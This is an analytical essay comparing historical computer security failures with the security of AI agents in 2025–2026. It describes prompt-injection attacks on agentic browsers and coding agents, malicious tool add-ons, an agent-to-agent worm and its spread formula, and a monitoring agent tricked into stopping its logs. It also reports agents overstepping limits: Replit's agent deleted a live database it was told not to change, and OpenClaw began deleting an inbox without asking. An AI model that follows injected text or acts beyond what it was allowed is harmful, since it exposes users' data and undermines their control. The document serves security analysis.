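Those vendors were slow to repair the holes. Programmers at Berkeley published fixes within two days, but more than a month later several companies reportedly still had none. Officials of one large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 different patches, and that getting a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Meanwhile, intruders broke into Livermore and the Mitre Corporation through another flaw, which Berkeley had patched in October. Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers but not on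 the one the intruders found. Livermore was still waiting for one vendor to supply its version of the patch.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, reacted fastest. It set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University and announced it on 6 December. The first call came that night. According to Slayton and Clarke, by the end of the first week the team had four part-time members, some of whom knew nothing about computer security. CERT could make recommendations but had no authority to give orders. William Scherlis, who was involved at the start, told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a place where institutions could share information they would rather not publish.

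An international network of such teams took much longer to build. When another worm spread in 1989, groups studying it separately made small mistakes that kept them from realizing they all had the same program. In 1990, eleven teams, nine of them US government agencies, formed what became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). By September 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American. Japan and Korea joined in 1998, and the first African teams in 2010. The founders had trusted one another because they knew one another personally, and they struggled to extend that trust to strangers and commercial rivals.

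All this made the Internet easier to repair but not much safer by design. Slayton and Clarke argue that by the late 1980s too much depended on the insecure standards for anyone to revise them easily, so the teams kept an insecure system running. Spafford, who had analysed the worm in 1988, complained 15 years later that people were still debating the same issues. By then programmers had introduced hundreds of flaws like the one Morris exploited in the lookup program, and many systems still allowed trusted logins.

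### Windows, macros and the worms of 1999–2001

In Windows 95, any program could do anything to any file. Steve Newman explains in *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* that this was because the system had to run software written for MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s. That software routinely relied on unrestricted access, so restricting access would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft had sold an alternative, Windows NT, since 1993. NT separated users and programs from one another, but it needed a more expensive computer and ran fewer of the old programs.

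Microsoft also allowed Word documents to contain macros, small programs that automate tasks such as filling in a form. A macro could run as soon as someone opened the document. Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in 1995.

Microsoft made a similar choice for the web. Its ActiveX technology, introduced in 1996, let a web page install a program with all the user's permissions. Before running the program, the browser showed who had signed it and asked the user whether to accept it. Sun Microsystems' rival technology, Java, ran programs from web pages in a sandbox, where they could not read the user's files and could contact only the server they came from. ActiveX programs could do more, but protection against harmful ones depended mostly on the user's decision whether to accept them.

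Critics soon showed that signing gave users little protection, because a signature identifies a program's author without showing what the program does. In 1996 a programmer published a properly signed ActiveX program that shut down the computer of anyone who accepted it. The following year, German hackers demonstrated one that secretly added a money transfer to the user's home-banking software. Java's sandbox also had flaws. Researchers at Princeton found several ways out of it, and Sun later allowed signed programs to leave it because developers wanted to do more than it permitted.

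In its defence, Microsoft said that its software attracted attackers because so many people used it, and that very tight security made software harder to use, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*. Both points were true, and they also explain why the damage was so large.

In March 1999 a Word macro called Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. In May 2000 ILOVEYOU mailed itself to everyone in the address book. GAO's *Information Security* notes that it harmed only Windows users who opened the attachment, but the message seemed to come from somebody they knew. Code Red, in 2001, spread without anyone opening an attachment. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*. Microsoft had published a patch about a month earlier.

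Microsoft's customers bore most of the cost of cleaning up, but people who had bought nothing from the company bore some of it too. Mail servers everywhere had to carry the extra messages, and Code Red's author had programmed it to flood the White House's website. The damage to Microsoft was mainly to its reputation. The Register complained that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make one simple change to its mail program, Outlook, so that malicious attachments no longer launched automatically.

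On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that from then on, when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". He conceded, in a passage quoted by IT World Canada, that the company had previously attracted users by adding new features and making its platform "richly extensible". About 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February for security training, according to a USENIX slide that cites the New York Times.

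Observers were cautious about Microsoft's security initiative. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes an analyst who said that Microsoft had patched one program after another without reconsidering the architecture that left them open to attack. The initiative was the company's third in a year, but Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, gave it a better chance than the earlier two because it came from top management.

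The timing fits a profit-seeking company. By 2002 Microsoft had won the market for desktop systems, so it had less to lose by slowing down. This roughly matches Anderson's account of "version 3". Microsoft was also about to sell .NET, a platform for online services, to customers who would have to trust it with more. The expected loss from poor security had begun to fall on Microsoft itself, and Gates warned that without better security people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of the company's work.

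The lasting result was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that a product team must complete before release, including training, a review of likely attacks and security testing. When Microsoft extended it to other products, their teams objected that it fitted only Windows, as a veteran of the programme recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). The company kept one process but let the requirements vary by product.

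It is hard to establish whether flaws became rarer. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than progress on speed or features. Two of the most disruptive worms, Slammer and Blaster, came in 2003, after the memo, though both attacked code written before it. Microsoft later counted 119 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows XP, released in 2001, and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process, a drop of 45%. But these are Microsoft's own counts. The number of flaws people find also depends on how hard they look, and fewer people used Vista.

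Design changes are better evidence than counts. Windows XP gave home users a system built on NT eight years after NT's release. A 2004 update turned on XP's firewall by default, which blocked the route the Blaster worm had used. Microsoft took longest to deal with macros, and only began blocking them by default in Office files from the Internet in 2022.

### Connected devices and Mirai

By the mid-2010s, manufacturers had sold millions of security cameras, video recorders and home routers that anyone on the Internet could log in to. Every unit of a model often had the same factory password, which was printed in the manual and sometimes couldn't be changed. This saved money, because giving each unit its own password complicates production and leads to calls from customers who have lost theirs. Many of these companies assembled devices from parts made by others, sold them at a thin margin and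 never issued an update.

Makers of connected devices had a clear warning in 2013, when an anonymous researcher revealed that he had taken over about 420,000 devices, mostly by trying obvious passwords or none, and had used them to map the Internet. His method was illegal, and device security changed little afterward.

Three years later three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that searched the Internet for such devices and tried to log in with about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. Researchers who later reconstructed its spread estimated that it infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. An attacker could order all the devices in such a network, called a botnet, to send traffic to one target at once. In September 2016 one such botnet hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of data per second. The three then published the code, presumably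 to make themselves harder to identify, and others began using it. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that directs web traffic, left users in parts of the United States and Europe unable to reach Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites for much of the day.

The victims had not made or bought the cameras. Akamai had been protecting Krebs's site for free and stopped because the attack was too expensive to absorb. The cameras used in the attack kept working normally, so their owners had no reason to complain to the shop. Researchers at Berkeley later estimated that the attack on Krebs cost the owners of some 24,000 devices about $324,000 in electricity and data, or $13.50 per device. Even if that is right, hardly any owner could have traced the charge to the camera.

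The market for secure agents may fail because buyers cannot recognise a secure product. With the cameras that Mirai infected, the bigger problem was that buyers had little reason to pay for better security, even if a rating on the box had shown them which cameras were secure. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Results, Not Resolutions*, told Congress after the attack on Dyn that the market could not correct this because neither buyer nor seller cared.

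One Chinese manufacturer recalled some of its cameras, and the three men who wrote the malware pleaded guilty in 2017. Britain banned shared factory passwords in 2024, about eight years after the attacks. The ban applies only to new products, so older cameras with shared passwords can stay in use for years.

### What Apple's restrictions bought

Apple took the opposite course with the iPhone. When it went on sale in June 2007, nobody outside Apple could write programs that ran directly on it. That October Steve Jobs, then the chief executive, announced that Apple would release tools for outside developers the next year. He said this was taking time because Apple wanted both to open the phone to developers and to protect its users from viruses. The App Store opened in July 2008. In effect Apple had delayed a valuable feature by about a year, partly for security, and the phone still sold well.

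The phone ran only programs that Apple had approved. Each one ran in its own sandbox and needed permission to use, for example, the phone's location. If a program turned out to be harmful, Apple could withdraw it from the store at once.

The results look good, though most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in it. Apple's software chief, defending the App Store in a lawsuit, testified in 2021 that the Mac, which lets people install programs from anywhere, had a level of malware that Apple found unacceptable, while the iPhone had far less. Google, whose Android phones allow both arrangements, reported for 2018 that it had found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only its store and on 0.68% of those that also had apps from elsewhere. People who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks, so the store probably does not account for the whole difference. Neither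 company's review stops every attack. In 2015, Apple approved many Chinese apps that contained malicious code because their developers had used a doctored copy of Apple's programming tool. Makers of commercial spyware have also broken into iPhones through messages, without an app.

The restrictions had serious drawbacks. Apple charged developers, who had no other way to reach iPhone users, up to 30% of their sales. It could also refuse or remove an app for reasons unrelated to malware. It held up Google's telephone service in 2009, removed tools for evading censorship in China in 2017, and in 2019 removed a map that protesters in Hong Kong were using to avoid the police. Apple also required other companies' web browsers to run on its engine. The European Union forced Apple to allow rival app stores from 2024.

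Some of these costs had little to do with security, since a sandbox would work just as well if Apple's commission were 5%. But the commission helps explain why Apple was willing to be strict, because controlling what people installed also brought in income. Apple also had no old iPhone programs to protect, while Microsoft in 1995 depended on a huge stock of existing programs and would have lost customers by being strict.

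An AI developer could copy part of Apple's approach, for example by approving every outside tool that its agent may use, but it would gain less than Apple did. Apple can inspect an app before anyone installs it, whereas hostile text on a hotel's web page may appear only a minute before an agent reads it. Apple's sandbox also keeps each app away from other apps' data, but people want agents because they can carry information from mail to a calendar and on to a booking site.

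### How far the comparison with agents holds

In the older cases, years passed between the first clear sign of a weakness and a general response to it.

| Weakness | Known since | Large incident | Response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords and open access on the research network | 1973 | 1988 | CERT, 1988 | 15 |
| Full access for every program in Windows | 1993, when NT offered a remedy | 1999 | Windows XP, 2001 | 8 |
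| Macros in Word documents | 1995 | 1999 | Blocked by default in files from the Internet, 2022 | 27 |
| Factory passwords on devices | 2013 | 2016 | British ban, 2024 | 11 |

One could choose other dates, and CERT did not fix weak passwords. In all four rows, the main response came after a large incident, and for macros and factory passwords it came at least eight years after.

Several writers expect agents to follow the same course. Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security*, a blog post from March 2026, compares a language model to the original operating mode of personal computer processors, in which instructions and data shared one memory and any program could overwrite any other. Defenders then relied on recognising known attacks, much as today's filters do. In Newman's example, antivirus software looked for files that had grown, because some viruses attached themselves to the end of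 a program. The Chernobyl virus then got around this check by hiding its code in unused gaps in the middle of the file, which left the length unchanged.

By the mid-1980s Intel was selling chips that could separate programs from one another, but home software did not make full use of them until 2001. Newman's main reservation about his own comparison is that the earlier problem had a known solution. Secure operating systems were well understood in 1995, and the difficulty was moving everyone's programs onto one. Nobody knows how to make a language model secure in that sense, even in principle.

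"Secure it later" worked for Windows because there was a known, safer design to move to. Agents have no known equivalent, so their outlook is worse. Microsoft could have made home users safer in 1995 by selling them NT, though they would have paid more and lost the use of some programs. An AI company that holds back an agent for a year may still not have a better model at the end of it. It can, however, put fixed rules around the model now, as CaMeL does, and accept a less useful product, which would be closer to Apple's choice than to Microsoft's.

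Agents are in a better position in other respects. A vendor in 1988 had to get patches to thousands of customers, some of whom it could not identify, and then rely on a part-time administrator to install them. The developer of an agent can usually change the model for all its users overnight. A handful of companies make most of the leading models, whereas no one was in charge of the Internet. Newman points out that developers also know far more about detecting malicious activity than they did in 1995.

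Developers of AI agents may have less time to improve security than the personal computer industry had. Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. Criminals were building tools for prompt injection by August 2026, when agents had been widely available for little more than a year.

A worm that spreads from agent to agent would be the closest parallel to 1988. Researchers built one in a laboratory in 2024, which tricked email assistants into forwarding a hostile message, and named it Morris II. Hooked on Mnemonics argues that trust, connections and the power to act are already present, and that all that is missing is density, because too few agents can yet reach one another. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the message to *n* people, a share *d* of them use an agent that would read it,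 and the injection works with probability *p*. Each hijacked agent then hijacks on average

$$R = n \times d \times p$$

others. The worm grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With Melissa's 50 recipients and an injection that works one time in ten, it needs more than 20% of them to use such agents. If the injection works one time in a hundred, *R* cannot exceed 0.5 even if everybody has one.

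The formula leaves out repeated messages and assumes that no two agents write to the same people. Still, it suggests that limiting attacks to a 1% success rate might be enough to stop a simple worm, though it is weak protection against a thief who can keep trying. The danger would return if agents each wrote to 500 people, or if a message worked much better against one popular product than against the rest. The machines that Morris infected mostly ran versions of the same system, and many agent products are similarly built on a few models.

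### Whether small accidents make people safer

In a commentary prompted by the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the Foundation for American Innovation draws a hopeful lesson from the Morris worm of 1988. A former National Security Agency official called the break-in the most consequential hack since that worm. In the Foundation's view, the worm was an accident that did limited harm. It destroyed nothing, its author's motives were clear, and it led to the creation of CERT. Perrow, who introduced the idea of normal accidents, thought that some technologies were better redesigned or abandoned. The Foundation replies that a society may reasonably prefer the accidents to the redesign, and that failures teach it how to respond. It argues that banning whole categories of experiment would therefore leave society less prepared for a deliberate attack.

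The IETF's *Helminthiasis of the Internet* records that universities had cleared the worm from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. They managed it because a few people happened to have each other's phone numbers. Without the scare, probably no one would have paid for a better way to coordinate.

The case for tolerating accidents is weaker than it sounds, partly because the outcome in 1988 was lucky. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files or stay hidden for weeks. People also learned only part of the lesson: they learned to respond to incidents but, as Spafford complained, kept writing software with the same flaws for the next 15 years. In the Gordon–Loeb model, an emergency team reduces the loss from a breach but not its probability. Such a team is worth having, but smaller losses also give a company less reason to prevent the next breach.

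A fast response helps most when the damage ends with the attack. An infected computer in 1988 worked normally again after a restart and a patch, but files that an agent has leaked can't be made private again. People also have to notice an accident before they can learn from it, and a copied mailbox is much easier to miss than thousands of stalled computers.

According to the commentary, the work begun in 1988 took until 2005 to complete, and people probably won't have that long this time.

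### Was openness a mistake?

If the Internet's designers had started with security, they might have built something that few people used. Clark argues that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different network. GAO had every reason to be strict when it wrote seven months after the worm, but it found no technical remedy that would fix all the weaknesses and preserve the access that researchers considered essential. For comparison, France's state telephone company ran Minitel, a closed and centrally managed network with millions of terminals, from the early 1980s. People could shop and bank on it years before the web existed, but outsiders could not build on it freely, and the company shut it down in 2012. Minitel is only one example, and it had other handicaps, such as its dated terminals.

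Something similar is true of Windows 95. Because any program could do anything, programmers could invent uses that Microsoft had never thought of, and people could keep the software they already owned. No one has measured how these benefits compare with the damage from viruses, but most users could have bought something more secure, so they evidently valued the benefits a good deal.

However, "openness" covers several decisions, and some of them brought little benefit. The Internet did not need people to use their initials as passwords, Outlook could have been a good mail program without launching attachments automatically, and cameras work just as well when each has its own password. These flaws were easy to correct, at least in new products, and specialists had described most of them before the damage was done. The kinds of openness that were harder to remove, such as giving old programs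 full access or connecting anyone who asked, are much easier to defend.

The same distinction applies to agents. An assistant is much less useful if it cannot read mail and browse the web, and a developer that accepts some risk to provide those abilities is making a choice people have made before, often with good results. Letting an agent email anyone when its task involves only the conference organisers is more like the factory password, as is testing a model's hacking skills with nobody watching the monitors.

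The defence of openness also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though the people harmed don't always share in the benefits. Most people who suffered from the worms of 1988 to 2003 did share in them, because they used the Internet or Windows themselves. But Krebs gained nothing from the cameras that knocked his site offline. Similarly, when an agent reads its user's mailbox, the people who emailed that user gain nothing from it.

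## Agents released with known weaknesses, 2025–2026

Security researchers had been describing prompt injection since 2022, so developers who released agents in 2025 and 2026 had plenty of warning. If incentives explain their decisions, the evidence should show that they knew about the weakness, made the easy fixes, and avoided those that would make the product less useful. But some developers may simply not have understood the danger, or may have been volunteers with little time. Others may have given users what they asked for, or reasonably bet that attacks would be rare.

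### Two browsers that act for their users

Comet and Atlas are web browsers with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and fill in forms. The agent works inside the user's browser, so it can reach any site where the user is logged in. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released Comet to its highest-paying subscribers on 9 July 2025 and made it free for everyone in October. OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October.

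Perplexity knew before it launched Comet that a hostile web page could be used to steal a user's Gmail messages. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack Comet, and in April 2025 the testers built five attacks that each stole messages when the user asked for a summary of such a page. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead as saying the work helped the company close these gaps before launch.

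Sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another attack of the same kind. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how a comment hidden on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity produced a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, so Brave published the details on 20 August, but then found that such attacks were still possible. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no stolen data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

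Other researchers also found flaws in Comet, so the evidence does not rest only on Brave, which was developing its own browser agent and stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment. PPC Land reports that Perplexity allegedly dismissed one set of findings as having "no security impact". In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded from those findings that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants".

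Perplexity took security seriously enough to pay for an audit before launch and to respond to Brave within days. But it left out one safeguard that users would have noticed. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, once started, does not stop to ask for approval, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive operations. They also found no published safety results for Comet and no documented sandbox.

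OpenAI was more open about the risk. In its launch announcement for ChatGPT Atlas, quoted by Willison, it admitted that its safeguards "don't eliminate every risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the next day its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Atlas offered a logged-out mode and a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away. Willison (2025) tried watch mode on GitHub and a bank's site, and reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent kept working after he switched to another program. He also thought it unfair to expect ordinary users to decide when logging in was safe.

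Before Atlas, OpenAI had released a more cautious agent, which ran in an isolated browser on OpenAI's servers. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* says OpenAI chose that design because of the danger of hidden instructions. With Atlas, OpenAI put the agent in the browser where users are logged in to their accounts, which made it more convenient and more dangerous. Atlas's logged-out mode kept part of the earlier protection. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI also adopted several of Brave's recommendations.

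Two months after the launch, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes a language model the company had trained to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, and improves it before making a final attempt. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

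OpenAI sold the agent before fixing its weaknesses. It hoped to find attacks before criminals did, but customers used the weaker version in the meantime.

### What the browsers lacked

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading what the user sees on another. An agent can get around this policy because it can read a hostile page and then open the user's email with her log-in. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described tests of several browsers with built-in agents. The testers made agents repeat false information, log the user into an attacker's account and leak data from other sites. They didn't name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate publication, so the results can't be attributed to Comet or Atlas.

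Many agent browsers also ran on versions of Chromium, the free software most browsers are built on, that were weeks or months behind on security updates. These delays are better evidence of haste than any prompt injection vulnerability, because every browser company knows how to install an update, and doing so takes nothing away from the user.

The missing isolation is harder to judge. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's log-ins, but concedes that this removes much of the convenience people want. It also proposes a more flexible rule, in which the browser lists the sites whose content has entered the conversation. The agent may contact any site if the list is empty, only the listed site if there is one, and no sites if there are more.

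Even the flexible rule would be a nuisance for the consultant's trip to Lisbon. Once the agent had read the invitation in her mailbox, it could not open a hotel's website, so she would have to start a new conversation and type in the dates herself. The vendors may have been careless, but they were also avoiding a loss of usefulness.

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now, warning that their default settings "prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. An employer can follow that advice easily if its staff already have another browser.

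All the attacks on Comet and Atlas described above were demonstrations by researchers or the developer. Incident counts can obscure this. For example, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes an Atlas flaw as an incident, not merely a hazard, because the flaw exists and someone could exploit it.

### A common plug for tools

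In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. With a shared standard, ten agents and 200 tools need 210 connectors, one for each agent and tool, instead of 2,000, one for every pair. Anyone can write the tool's half of the connection, called a server.

The saving depends on other people adopting the standard, so Anthropic had good reason to make adoption easy and, as in Anderson's account of software platforms, to leave out compulsory security. In the first version of MCP, Anthropic recommended that users approve each tool's use but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. That version also had no standard way for a server on the Internet to check who was calling and what the caller was allowed to do.

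Anthropic added such a check in March 2025, the same month OpenAI adopted the protocol. In June, Anthropic tightened the rules so that a log-in issued for one server would not work at another. By December, it counted more than 10,000 public servers.

This order of events fits the incentive account, but Anthropic may simply have built what people needed first, since most early servers ran on the user's own computer, where a log-in check matters less. Anthropic also gave the protocol away, though it still stood to gain because Claude becomes more valuable as it can use more tools. Without internal records, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic deliberately traded security for adoption or just developed the protocol in stages.

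The later features also do not solve prompt injection, because a server with a perfect log-in check can still pass on a stranger's text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites a demonstration in which an agent connected to the code-sharing site GitHub through MCP read a malicious public bug report and leaked the contents of private projects.

Real abuse has also occurred. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial server for the email service Postmark was secretly copying its users' outgoing messages to an outside address. The attack didn't need prompt injection because users had installed the malicious server themselves.

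### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the assistant now called OpenClaw in November 2025 as a free personal project. It spread widely in late January 2026, as its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The assistant ran on its owner's computer, accepted instructions through messaging apps, and could read files, run programs and use online accounts. Unless the owner set up a sandbox, it had the same permissions as the owner.

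Other default settings also made OpenClaw less secure. It stored passwords and access keys in unencrypted files, according to the security company Adversa AI. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, whose connection to the project is unclear, says that the program originally accepted connections from any network and later only from the computer it ran on. According to Securonix, some misconfigured installations treated every connection as if it came from the owner's machine and skipped the login check.

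Security companies searched the Internet for copies of OpenClaw that strangers could reach. Adversa AI and Securonix compiled the first three counts below, and the last comes from CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026).

| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Late January | From about 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
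| SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214 |
| Independent analysis of Censys data | By March | 63,070 |

SecurityScorecard judged that 63% of the copies it observed were vulnerable and that attackers could run programs on about 15,200 of them. All these companies have something to sell, but they searched separately and each found tens of thousands of reachable copies. A reachable copy had not necessarily been broken into, and owners often turned their copies on and off.

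OpenClaw users can install add-ons called skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and criminals almost immediately began uploading malicious ones. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports at least 14 uploaded between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February researchers had found more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Koi Security then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of those apparently came from a single campaign.

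Later counts of malicious skills were higher. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* gives 824, and CyberDesserts gives 1,184. But the marketplace had also grown, first to more than 10,700 skills and then to more than 13,700, so the malicious share fell from 12% to roughly 8%. Many of these skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to install programs that steal passwords. The figures count skills rather than victims, so the size of the harm remains unknown.

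Steinberger responded with modest measures. He required anyone publishing a skill to have a GitHub account at least a week old, and added a way to report suspicious skills, according to The Verge Today. ClawHub also began scanning skills for known malware. Wired reported in February that Meta and other technology companies had told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work computers, and Bloomberg reported in March that China was restricting its use at banks and government agencies. That month the chipmaker Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach.

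### Which explanation fits

The developers largely knew about the weaknesses in their agents. Perplexity had its audit, OpenAI described the problem to its customers, and OpenClaw's developers told users in the documentation that no set-up was perfectly secure.

Volunteer development partly explains OpenClaw's defaults, since Steinberger had no security department. He also had no sales to protect, so competitive pressure cannot explain his choices. But his case doesn't refute the incentive account, which depends on who bears the losses as well as who earns the revenue. A volunteer who gives software away bears even less of his users' losses than a company does, and he can also gain from its popularity. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, though nothing suggests he had planned this when he chose the defaults.

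User demand is clear in all three cases. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 33% to their web browser, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Only 20% had given them access to financial accounts, so people seem to be more careful where they can see the danger. This demand is part of the commercial pressure, because it makes an early and permissive release profitable.

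The most serious alternative explanation for these releases is that companies bet attacks would be rare. *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, written in 2025, found no known attacks in practice beyond researchers' tests and a few clumsy tricks in academic papers. It also cites a Google security manager who called real attacks "exceedingly rare". A company that launched a browser that year could reasonably expect several months with few attacks.

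A low chance of attack only justifies leaving out expensive safeguards. It is a poor reason to run an outdated browser or accept connections from the whole Internet, because those faults cost little to fix. Where developers left them in, haste or inattention is a better explanation than careful calculation. Even when developers did weigh the risk carefully, part of it fell on other people, whose mail could be compromised.

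### Real attacks and accidents by late 2026

Several groups have looked for prompt injections outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, which found about 12,000 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. Site owners had placed about 80% of them on their own pages. Many were meant to protect content from AI systems or detect bots, and others to improve somebody's reputation. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but the rate was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

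Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and these looked like experiments, but the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects a further rise because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to cut costs. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by July the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

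Nakibly and Babo made the most thorough count of attacks on GitHub, where agents sort bug reports and review code written by strangers. They found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items, about one in 3.3 million. More than half targeted a project's own agents, and one in five included the names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, an attacker tried to extract an access key from an agent working on Google's Gemini CLI project. The researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text.

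These figures give a rough estimate of the risk for one project. If its agent reads 10,000 items a year, it has about a 1 in 330 chance of meeting an attack. If attacks succeed 19% of the time and do 50,000 euros of damage, the expected loss is about 29 euros a year. This small loss supports the developers who expected attacks to be rare. But attackers choose their targets, so a famous project faces a much higher risk, and the search missed attacks in visible text. Since removing hidden comments costs almost nothing, even an expected loss of 29 euros may be enough to justify it.

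In February 2026, somebody published a tampered version of Cline, a popular coding agent, that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. People downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, and the damage was small only because OpenClaw is not malware. Cline used an agent to sort its bug reports, and the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a hostile report could lead, through that agent, to the credentials needed to publish a new version. The attacker appears to have used this route.

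In May and June, two waves of self-spreading malware infected hundreds of software packages. The first compromised more than 170, and thieves took a limited number of credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the malware used the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor to stay on infected machines. The malware resembles the worm Willison predicted, but it appears to have spread mainly through the software supply chain rather than by manipulating one agent after another.

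The evidence for other cases is weaker. The company Forever Security reported catching a live attack on a customer's coding agent before the attack did meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a director of the security company Check Point described how intruders misled an agent monitoring a company's logs, so that it stopped recording their activity for a while. He did not name the affected company, and both accounts come from firms that sell protection against such attacks.

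Agents have also done damage with no attacker involved. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. He restored the data, and Replit quickly began separating test databases from live ones. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw from deleting her inbox, although she had told it to ask first. The best-known agent break-ins of 2026 happened during laboratories' own tests, not with customers.

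Replit made repairs quickly after a customer noticed the harm at once and complained in public, but data thefts are seldom noticed and publicised so quickly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) found relatively few documented real-world attacks and notes that criminals prefer cheaper methods such as phishing. But the studies it cites for that preference date from 2023 and 2024, before most of these agents existed. It also points out that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for only six months, which may be too short to recognise an attack prepared gradually.

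## When AI laboratories paused or held back

In 2026, the companies that sold agents with known weaknesses also stopped training runs, withheld models and moved engineers to security work. Each decision lost them time or money, and no law specifically required it. The reasons for these decisions, and how soon the companies returned to normal, are some of the best evidence on whether a developer will be careful despite such losses.

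### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with each ability would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

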